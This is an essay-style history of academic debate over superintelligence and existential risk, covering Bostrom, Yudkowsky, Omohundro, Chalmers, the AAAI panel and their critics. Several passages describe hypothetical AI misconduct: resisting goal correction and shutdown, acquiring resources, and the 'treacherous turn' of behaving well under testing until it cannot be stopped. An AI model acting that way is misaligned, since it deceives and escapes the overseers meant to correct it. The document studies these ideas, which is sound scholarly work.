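- Shrieks: posthumanity arrives in a very narrow form, for example because a single uploaded mind makes itself superintelligent and imposes its own preferences.
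- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation slowly loses nearly everything of value, for example because competition eliminates anybody who spends resources on play.

Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among both the bangs and the shrieks. In his example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He cited Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for a fuller analysis. He thought it extremely unlikely that people would fight a conventional war against robots of about human ability, as they do in films.

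The definition contains a good deal of transhumanist hope. If technology stalled and people lived on for a million years much as they do now, Bostrom would count that as an existential disaster, because humanity would have missed its potential. The definition also refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than to humans, so if machines replaced us, as Moravec expected, that would not necessarily be a catastrophe, provided they achieved something sufficiently valuable. Somebody who thinks ordinary human life is good enough, or that human survival matters in itself, could reject both implications and still fear extinction.

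Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent. This was a subjective judgement, not derived from separate estimates for each risk, and it was not mainly about AI. He roughly ranked the bangs by probability, with the misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

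Bostrom disagreed with Joy on policy. He thought a complete ban on a profitable technology was practically impossible, so he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, since it could advise people on policy and help them build defences. However, he accepted that a coalition of states might have to use force against a country that refused to control nanotechnology.

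Bostrom, an academic philosopher then at Yale, had now made catastrophe his main subject. He still published the paper in the transhumanists' own journal, the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

### "With great care, as soon as possible"

A year later, Bostrom (2003) wrote a short paper about AI alone, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He agreed with the young Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could be better than humans at moral reasoning, to the extent that morality can be reasoned about. But he treated its motives as a separate matter that its designers would have to settle. A superintelligence might have the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible, and would then resist any attempt to change that aim. Bostrom had already given an example of an arbitrary goal in 1998, with park benches, but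 he now stressed the resistance, which would prevent the programmers from correcting a mistake.

Bostrom expected resistance because an agent judges its options by the goals it has now. If its top goal is X, and it sees that adopting Y instead would make X less likely, it has a reason to keep X. He used this argument mainly to reassure readers that a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly, just as a true friend does not want to become somebody who would hurt you. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence given the wrong goal would keep it. Bostrom noted that the argument may not apply to humans, who often have no clear top goal. He recommended giving a superintelligence one, which is good advice only if the designers choose the right goal.

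Bostrom listed at least as many benefits as dangers. He wrote that a superintelligence could eliminate disease and poverty, stop ageing and greatly increase people's intellectual and emotional capacities. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build one, "with great care, as soon as possible".

That conclusion depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity if it comes first, and that superintelligence has a 30 percent chance whenever it comes. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 70 percent. But if the extra years before a later superintelligence allowed researchers to reduce its risk to 10 percent, the chance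 with nanotechnology first would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, and waiting would be better. The case for hurrying therefore depends largely on how much safer a later superintelligence would be, which Bostrom did not say.

### Why a vast future is a reason for caution

In the same year, Bostrom (2003) published *Astronomical Waste*, a more general argument about speed and safety. The paper begins with what is lost through delay. Stars are burning in regions where nobody lives, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people with good lives.

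Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The supercluster could therefore run 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once. If each life lasts a century, a delay of one century means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which he rounded up to 10^29.

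For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person, Bostrom offered a lower figure, based on ten billion biological humans around each star. That gives 10^23 people at a time and a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. He said that the exact numbers did not matter so long as they were huge.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though the argument so far seems overwhelmingly to favor rushing. An existential catastrophe could prevent humanity from ever settling space, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last. He judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

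A simple model gives the same result. Let p be the probability that humanity eventually settles space, let T be the number of years for which it could then flourish, and suppose that each of those years is equally valuable. The expected value is p × T. Now suppose that waiting d years raises the probability by 0.01. The expected value becomes (p + 0.01) × (T − d), and the two are equal when

d = 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01).

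If T is a billion years and the probability rises from 99 to 100 percent, d is exactly ten million years. If it rises from 50 to 51 percent, d is about 19.6 million years.

The case for caution grows with the size of the future humanity can hope for. If humanity had only a thousand years in space ahead of it, the same one-point improvement from 99 to 100 percent would justify waiting just ten years. Because Bostrom's hopes were enormous, he told utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". The meaning of "astronomical waste" later shifted towards risk too. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference page for effective altruists, Bostrom meant the value lost through delay, but later writers typically mean the value lost if humanity never settles space or does so badly.

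The argument depends on several moral premises. Future lives have to be worth living, and creating an additional happy person has to be good. The value of lives has to add up, at least roughly, so that a trillion good lives are far better than a billion. It also has to be right to maximise expected value, even when most of that value lies in a future that may never happen.

Finally, good things in the far future must count about as much as good things now. Bostrom wrote that the waste would still be enormous even if we discounted the future somewhat, but the comparison between risk and delay depends much more on the discount rate. If we discount value by 1 percent a year, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk justifies a delay of about one year when success is nearly certain, and about two years when the chance of success is 50 percent. Bostrom noted that utilitarians usually reject such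 discounting, since a life does not seem to matter less merely because it comes later.

Bostrom raised an objection to the premise about creating happy people. On a "person-affecting" view, our obligations are mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway, and nobody is wronged by never being born. On this view, extinction would be bad because it cuts existing lives short. If about six billion people each lost perhaps forty years, the total would be 240 billion years of life. That would be a terrible disaster, but Bostrom thought it was in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically take priority over everything else.

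He replied that people alive today might live to enjoy the vast future. A singularity or a breakthrough against ageing could come within their lifetimes, and he thought it unreasonable to put the probability below 1 percent, given how often technological forecasts fail. If the benefit to each survivor is astronomical, even a 1 percent chance of it is very valuable, so avoiding extinction would be extremely important on the person-affecting view as well.

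The reply works, but it weakens much of the case for patience, as Bostrom acknowledged. If the aim is to save people who are alive now, many of them will die during any delay. In *Existential Risks* he had put the death rate at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. For six billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 60 million lives. On those figures, reducing the risk by one point justifies a delay of only a little over a year, if success is otherwise nearly certain. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to wait one year or ten million, depending on whether they count people who might never exist.

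### From possible accident to default

In Bostrom's early papers, a superintelligence destroys humanity because somebody made a mistake. Between 2008 and 2012 he, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro went further, arguing that harm was likely unless designers succeeded at something difficult. Their argument depended mainly on two claims.

One idea behind this change was that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and held that more or less any level of it could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach or to calculate more digits of pi. Yudkowsky had defended a similar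 view in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. He described human minds as a tiny region in a huge space of possible minds, and thought that people who expect an AI to share human motives are generalising from that region.

The main objection is that this idea of intelligence is too narrow. Part of being intelligent is asking whether one's goals make sense, and a mind that could outthink every human scientist might notice that counting sand is pointless. Chalmers had traced the disagreement to Hume, who held that reason doesn't settle our ultimate aims, and Kant, who on some readings held that a fully rational being must be moral. Developing this objection in a 2022 article in the journal *Ratio*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the prediction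 that AI will surpass us relies on a general sense of intelligence that includes thinking about goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis is plausible only if intelligence means skill at choosing means. If so, an argument for existential risk can't combine the two claims.

The danger does not depend on how we define "intelligence", though Müller and Cannon are right that the word must be used carefully. A machine could be excellent at science, strategy and persuasion, and able to discuss whether its goal is worthwhile, without the discussion changing what it does. As Bostrom argued in 2003, an agent that considers replacing its goal will judge the replacement by the goal it already has. To rule out such a machine, a critic has to show that moral understanding necessarily motivates any mind that has it, which is the assumption Yudkowsky abandoned. The orthogonality thesis is only about what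 is possible, so it shows that we cannot rely on intelligence to produce good aims, but not how likely bad ones are.

The other claim is that agents with very different goals will share some intermediate aims. Omohundro set this out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a conference paper that begins with a robot built to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could then win no more games. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it play better, and to protect its goal from alteration, because a robot with a different goal would win fewer games. Nobody programmed these tendencies, but Omohundro expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence, and listed the common intermediate aims as preserving oneself, keeping one's goals, improving one's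 own mind, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

A machine could therefore be dangerous without being hostile to humans. If its only goal were to calculate pi, we would still be using matter and energy that it could turn into computers, and we might try to switch it off. Yudkowsky made the same point in his 2008 chapter, where he wrote that an AI could use your atoms for something else without hating you.

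Critics reply that an agent can have reason to acquire some resources without having reason to take everything. A robot that wants to win one game of chess would gain almost nothing by conquering the world first, and the attempt might get it switched off. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asking which choices rationality would favour if an agent's desires were selected at random. He found a tendency for the agent to preserve its desires and to make choices that leave more options open later, but no general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

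Defenders can answer that the dangerous cases are agents with open-ended goals and great power. An agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more metal, and if it is strong enough, it risks little by taking ours. That is reasonable, but it means instrumental convergence supports a forecast of disaster only for machines that plan far ahead, try to get as much of something as possible and could win a conflict with humanity. The argument does not establish whether engineers will build such machines.

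The two claims don't rule out the simple solution of giving the machine a good goal, but Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter gave a reason to think this would be hard. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then value it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. In a reply that Yudkowsky quoted in *Magical Categories* (2008), Hibbard wrote that machines with better recognition than any human "will certainly not be fooled" by these pictures.

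Hibbard was surely right that a superintelligence would know the difference between a happy person and a picture of one, but Yudkowsky worried about which it would value. Every smiling face in a set of training examples fits both the goal "make people happy" and the goal "produce things shaped like this", so the examples alone do not determine which goal the machine learns. By the time it is clever enough to understand what its designers meant, it may already have the second goal and a reason to keep it. How often training goes wrong in this way is an empirical question, and in 2008 nobody had a machine capable enough to test it.

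## Why did most academics dismiss the singularity, and how were they answered?

While Bostrom and Yudkowsky worked out why superintelligence might be lethal, most academics ignored the subject. In 2010 Chalmers could name only a few exceptions. One was the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Chalmers guessed that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had put scholars off, and thought their resistance was a shame.

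Other academics considered the singularity and rejected it. They mostly argued that machines cannot think, that technical progress will not keep accelerating, or that belief in the singularity is a faith rather than a scientific forecast.

### The AAAI panel

AI researchers gave their most formal judgment of the singularity in 2009. In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, had set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. AAAI lists twenty-five panel members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were not on the panel, but its members knew the ideas they were assessing, since AAAI's description of the study cites Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity.

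In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They treated both the hopes and the fears as popular exaggerations. They gave Kurzweil as their example of the utopian view and thought novels and films had fuelled the fear of catastrophe. The panelists wanted to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were.

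The interim report gives hardly any reasons for this verdict. It does not discuss the argument, which Omohundro and Yudkowsky had published the year before, that a capable machine with the wrong goal could be dangerous without being hostile. The best clue to the panel's thinking is a comparison with the molecular biologists who had met at the same site, Asilomar in California, in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman noted that the biologists had faced urgent, fast-moving developments, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a decent reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen soon, but it does little to show that one will never happen.

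The panel still recommended research that people worried about AI would have wanted. Its members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying how complex systems can behave would be valuable for minimising surprises. Some wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly, which would help researchers estimate its likelihood and risks. For the shorter term, the panel suggested work on machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainties, smoother handovers between automated and human control, and defences against malware that learns. Researchers could support all of this work, much of which would now count as AI safety, without believing in a singularity.

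### Chalmers's argument and the replies to it

Chalmers set out his argument in numbered premises so that critics would have to say which step they rejected. His equivalence premise was that human-level AI will exist, and he gave two arguments for it. The first was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

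The extension premise is that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human. It relies on engineers reaching the human level by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve. Chalmers pointed out that human reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating brains may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain would still have only ordinary intelligence. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and Chalmers expected them to reach the human level by an extendible method or to find one soon afterwards.

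The amplification premise covers the remaining progress to superintelligence. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This rules out the shrinking gains that would stop Good's explosion. The thesis has to hold for many generations of machines, though not forever.

Chalmers also gave a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. It requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and another that we care about, such as skill at science, war or diplomacy, that rises with it. The second condition matters because few people would have reason to care about an explosion in programming ability alone.

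Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were disinclination and active prevention. When he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent research toward it, because that would make it more likely that a foreign power reached it first.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, printed twenty-six replies in 2012. The guest editor, Awret (2012), recalled in *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed on the project at a party at the end of a consciousness conference. By Chalmers's count, about four replies held that a singularity was likely, another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholly sceptical.

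Chalmers classified six of the eight AI researchers who replied as favourable, a surprising result for an idea that most academics supposedly dismissed. The AAAI panel had been sceptical only three years earlier. The selection of contributors probably explains much of the difference, since the eight included Kurzweil. The symposium is therefore weak evidence of what the profession thought, but it shows that believers and sceptics were arguing in the same academic journal by 2012.

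Only three of the seven outright sceptics discussed the premises in detail. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that nobody focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that his argument depended largely on it.

### "Machines cannot think"

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of this objection in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rulebook to answer questions written in Chinese. The man could answer perfectly without understanding any of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however well the program performs.

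Chalmers replied that, for this argument, we can define intelligence entirely by what a system does. If a machine can design better machines, invent weapons and outwit governments, it will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

This reply succeeds, but it doesn't address Searle's own conclusion, which matters more to people who hope for the singularity than to those who fear it. Kurzweil and Moravec promised that people could survive as software. If Searle is right, the software might behave exactly like the person without being conscious. But a superintelligence that would take our bodies apart for their atoms would be just as dangerous if it weren't conscious.

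The physicist Roger Penrose doubted that computers could even match human performance. He cited Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose thought that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their minds cannot be following rules of that kind. The usual answer is that we can see that such a statement is true only if we know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about the rules of their own mind. Chalmers added that even if Penrose were right, the brain would still be a physical system using some unusual quantum process, and engineers might learn to use the same process.

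In the symposium, Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers cannot create machines of a more powerful computational class, and so cannot reach superintelligence. Chalmers answered that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, and that this class could also include minds far more intelligent than Einstein's.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had the most practical objection. He held that human skill does not consist of following explicit rules, so researchers would never reproduce it by writing down rules. In a paper, he and his brother Stuart described two rival schools of AI. One used logic and treated minds and computers as systems that manipulate symbols, while the other used statistics and saw its work as an idealised neuroscience.

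Dreyfus also warned of a "first step fallacy", the assumption that early success means a field is progressing toward its final goal. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* illustrates it with a monkey that gets a little nearer the moon by climbing a tree, but will never land there. The philosopher Luciano Floridi used a similar image in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon* and called true AI logically possible but utterly implausible.

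Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his time. *AI prediction case study 2*, a retrospective on his forecasts, concludes that the computer scientists of 1965 should at least have accepted that he might be right, and watched whether their field kept repeating the same cycle of success, excitement, difficulty and stalling. But his objection was to symbolic methods. He allowed that the brain might be a non-symbolic mechanism, such as a neural network, and engineers went on to build neural networks.

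Three other contributors to the symposium thought AI would leave out something essential. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, Francis Heylighen stressed having a body, and Chris Nunn stressed culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could give an AI a body and put it among other intelligent beings. This might take much longer than simulating a brain alone, but he had allowed for a timeline of centuries.

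### "Progress will not run away"

A sceptic can accept that machines will become intelligent and still deny that they will improve explosively. Growth often looks explosive for a while and then levels off, following an S-shaped curve. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a 1960 model which implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if the growth of the time continued, whereas the population is now a little over eight billion.

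In the symposium, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as having at least a certain size. That is true, but it leaves open whether steps of that size will remain possible, and he admitted that he had no conclusive argument that they would. He thought it would be very surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence. Much of the advantage might also come from speed. A being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in the years of the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us even if its ideas were no cleverer than theirs.

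He also passed on a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. The teacher defined a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Nobody expects this to happen, partly because pupils' brains limit how much any teacher can achieve. Good's argument has the same form, so its plausibility depends on what is different about machines.

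The computer scientist Toby Walsh collected several objections of this kind in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, published in *AI Magazine* in 2017. He distinguished the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at it, and noted that a dog that thought much faster would still not play chess. He also noted that some computational problems get harder so quickly that even exponentially better machines make little progress on them. Walsh disputed only the runaway growth in machine intelligence, not the prediction that machines would surpass people. His point about hard problems would count against an intelligence explosion only if designing better AI were one of them, and people have improved AI a great deal without finding the best possible design.

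Thorstad eventually examined the proportionality thesis closely, as Chalmers had wanted. Chalmers had defended it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad objected that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

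Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas get harder to find, as Hanson had suggested in 1998. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because the research effort behind them grew eighteenfold. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had assumed that this effort was roughly constant, and used the steady improvement to suggest that progress gets easier as machines get better. Because the effort in fact grew, the same history suggests that progress got harder.

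This is strong evidence that research becomes harder, but machines that do research also add to the effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of AI's abilities doubles the research effort the machines supply. If every doubling requires 1.5 times as much effort as the last, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before. When the first doubling takes a year, all the others fit into the following three years, unless something else intervenes. If every doubling requires three times as much effort as the last, each takes half as long again, and progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so whether there is an explosion depends on whether the effort supplied grows faster than the effort required.

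Bottlenecks are therefore a more serious problem for the singularity. If a process has ten equally long steps and machines make nine of them instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Thorstad mentions mining, building factories and generating energy as steps that nobody can speed up a thousandfold overnight. A million artificial researchers would not do a million times as much research if they had to share a few computers to run their experiments.

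Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. This argument is less convincing because Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. Chalmers had already noted that his argument might succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of that measure. A better measure is what the machines can do, such as how much research they complete in a year.

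*Rebooting the Singularity* defends the idea of a singularity against recent philosophical critics with theoretical and empirical arguments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of the disruption does not require machines to improve themselves. They expect perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if computing power stops growing.

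Thorstad accepts that people can argue for catastrophe without assuming an intelligence explosion, but he thinks those who do have more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rival developers have time to catch up and governments have time to react, so anyone who predicts disaster must explain how machines without overwhelming superiority would defeat everybody else.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor shifted the argument from how AI is invented to how it is used. They compared AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They argued that AI methods can improve quickly while businesses, hospitals and governments adopt them slowly, which gives society time to adapt. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform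 society are more about the history and future of technological change than about the technologies themselves. In this dispute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread as electricity did, while their opponents doubt that the comparison holds for a technology able to do the reorganising itself.

### "It is a faith"

The religious scholar Robert Geraci called the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil "Apocalyptic AI". According to Geraci and Robinson's summary of his work, which began with a 2006 essay, he argued that both writers borrowed the structure of their claims from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. In those texts, believers are dissatisfied with the present world and await a transformed one, which they will enter in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil replace the purified body with software. Cole-Turner (2012) made a similar comparison with the popular Christianity of Hal Lindsey,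 who wrote bestsellers about the end times.

The resemblance to religion is real, and it is a good reason to check whether wishful thinking has influenced the forecasts, especially when forecasters expect immortality to arrive within their own lifetimes. But it doesn't show that the forecasts are false, because a prediction can satisfy a religious longing and still be correct. The comparison also fits the hopeful writers much better than the worried ones, who describe outcomes without any salvation, such as an AI filling the universe with paperclips.

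In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, Bringsjord and two colleagues more directly accused believers in the singularity of fideism, or believing on faith. They compared the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, as a momentous event that nobody can currently observe. They looked for proof or strong empirical evidence that it would happen and found neither, though they did not conclude that it would not happen.

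The editors printed comments after such chapters, often by people who disagreed, and Vinge answered this one. He thought that pure reasoning was little use outside mathematics and that decisive experiments were rarely available for questions about future technology, so it was sensible to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. This is a good defence of people who treat the singularity as a possibility worth preparing for, but it doesn't defend those who confidently name the year, and the accusation applied best to them.

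The volume also reprinted the AAAI panel's interim report, followed by two more comments. The machine learning researcher Itamar Arel thought the report reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that simply dismissing human-level AI could be a historic mistake. Vinge agreed with several of the panel's points, but added that talk of the singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster. He expected more and more people to join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons". He had written about human extinction in 1993, so he seems to have become more optimistic during the period when Bostrom and Yudkowsky were growing more worried.

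### What AI progress has overtaken

AI has now refuted some of these objections in practice. By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Penrose may still be right that mathematicians have some non-computational insight, but machines evidently do not need it to prove hard theorems. Floridi was confident that true AI was utterly implausible, which also looks mistaken. He later argued that AI acts successfully without being intelligent. That view is easier to defend but not very reassuring, because the ability to act successfully is what makes a machine dangerous.

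The AAAI panel's comfort did not last either. About five years later, Selman reported in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides, that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of trying. He still listed common sense as an important unknown, and his example was the kind of question chatbots now answer easily: if a large ball crashed through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam, does "it" mean the ball or the table?

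Even recent dismissals are already out of date. El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that human researchers had originated every major advance in AI design of the previous three years, and that no system had shown sustained self-improvement. He added that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6 while research spending had risen almost fivefold. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit. A year later, AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so progress no longer depends on human researchers alone.

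That does not settle the argument about growth. Machines now do part of the work that Good expected of them, but an explosion also requires their improvements to outpace the rising difficulty of research and overcome bottlenecks in chips, energy and experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about adoption still holds too, since a hospital takes far longer to reorganise than the day a computer might need to check a new proof. Searle's argument is no stronger or weaker than it was in 1980, because no machine's performance could refute it.

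### Dismissal was not a separate stage

Academic objections began before the hope of the 1990s and continued after early warnings of risk, although the common account places dismissal between that hope and the alarm of the 2020s. Dreyfus and Searle had published their objections before Vinge popularised the singularity, and Penrose was writing at the same time as the Extropians. The AAAI panel gave its verdict nine years after Joy's warning and seven years after Bostrom's paper on existential risks. Not all academics dismissed the idea in the years between. One of the five commentators Bostrom replied to in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, published in the journal *Futures*, already agreed that the prospect of machines outsmarting humans deserved serious attention.

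Scepticism continued after the alarm had spread. In 2019, more than 1,200 people came to hear Chalmers and the philosopher Daniel Dennett discuss the question "Is Superintelligence Impossible?" (Brockman, 2019). Dennett had complained that alarm about the singularity distracted from more pressing dangers. AAAI (2025) gave AGI its own chapter in a new panel report, but according to Brookings, 76 percent of the researchers surveyed for it doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. Dismissal therefore persisted alongside both hope and alarm, although it lost ground among AI researchers in the years after 2009, if Selman's impression was right.

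The critics' main target changed more clearly than their arguments did. Geraci wrote about the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil, and the AAAI panel named Kurzweil and blamed fiction for people's fears. Floridi's 2016 essay was called *Should We Be Afraid of AI?*, and El Louadi wrote against two publications that predicted catastrophe. There are exceptions, such as Logan and Braga's special issue, *AI and the Singularity: A Fallacy or a Great Opportunity?*, whose subtitle leaves out the possibility of disaster. But sceptics usually attack the version of an idea they meet most often, and by the mid-2010s that was increasingly the prediction of disaster.

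## When did catastrophic risk from AI become a mainstream academic subject?

Around 2014 and 2015, prominent AI researchers began to accept catastrophic risk as a respectable research problem. From 2023, several of the field's most-cited scientists urged governments to take the possibility of human extinction seriously. The typical AI researcher's views changed much less. In every large survey since 2016, the median respondent has put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at about 5 percent.

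### Four editions of a textbook

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has been the standard university textbook on AI since 1995. They ended the first edition by asking what would happen if AI succeeded, but said little in answer. In the second, published in 2003, they listed the end of the human race among six risks of AI. They also described Good's ultraintelligent machine and Vinge's singularity, but doubted that progress would accelerate indefinitely, because earlier technologies had followed S-shaped curves.

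The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook came out in December 2009, a few months after the AAAI panel's sceptical verdict. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and to cite Yudkowsky. It also repeated Omohundro's warning about the chess program. Students had been able to read about extinction since 2003, but the 2009 edition added a short account of how an ordinary goal could be dangerous and what a designer might do about it.

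In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), Russell and Norvig moved the dangers of AI from the end of the book to the opening chapter. Earlier editions had presented AI as the study of machines that achieve the objectives people give them. Russell and Norvig now criticized this definition of the field's aim, which they called the "standard model." They argued that it breaks down as machines become more powerful, because people cannot be relied on to state their objectives completely and correctly.

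The textbook is weaker evidence about the profession than it looks, because Russell had meanwhile become a leading advocate of research on the danger. He also wrote *Human Compatible*, co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science*, and signed the main public statements of 2015, 2023 and 2025, so these milestones are not independent of one another.

### *Superintelligence* and its reviewers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, is the fullest statement of the argument that AI is dangerous. He had spent a paragraph on the subject in 1998, but he gave it most of this book, including a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" He combined the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence with the claim that one project's AI might improve so much faster than its rivals that it could overrule everybody else.

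Bostrom added an argument about testing, which he called the "treacherous turn". Developers will watch an AI in a controlled setting and release it if it behaves well. But an AI that has the wrong goal and understands its situation will also behave well while it is weak, because otherwise people would modify it or switch it off. It would act on its real goal only once nobody could stop it. Good behaviour in tests therefore doesn't distinguish a safe AI from one that is waiting until it can't be stopped. The argument applies only to AIs that can recognise a test and plan beyond it, which none could do in 2014.

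He also gave up the word "singularity", though he still hoped for a posthuman future. People had used the word in too many senses, he wrote, and it had acquired "techno-utopian connotations". He preferred "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence".

The book sold well and reviewers took it seriously, though not all were persuaded. *The Economist*'s reviewer thought that a second intelligent species would matter enough to deserve hard thinking, even if the prospect was remote. The computer scientist Ernest Davis was more critical in a 2015 review for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He doubted that great intelligence would bring nearly unlimited power, and he thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine acceptable ethics. Davis suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people, whom the machine couldn't manipulate, and telling it to do nothing that most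 of them would have seriously disapproved of.

Davis's point about power is a good one. A brilliant person can still be kept in prison, and Bostrom's argument needed the machine to turn its intelligence into control over the world. The proposal about ethics is less convincing because it has the same weakness as Hibbard's smiling faces. A machine could identify what the dead would have disapproved of and still do it. Still, a leading AI journal was now publishing an argument over how to control a superintelligence, a question the AAAI panel had barely discussed six years earlier.

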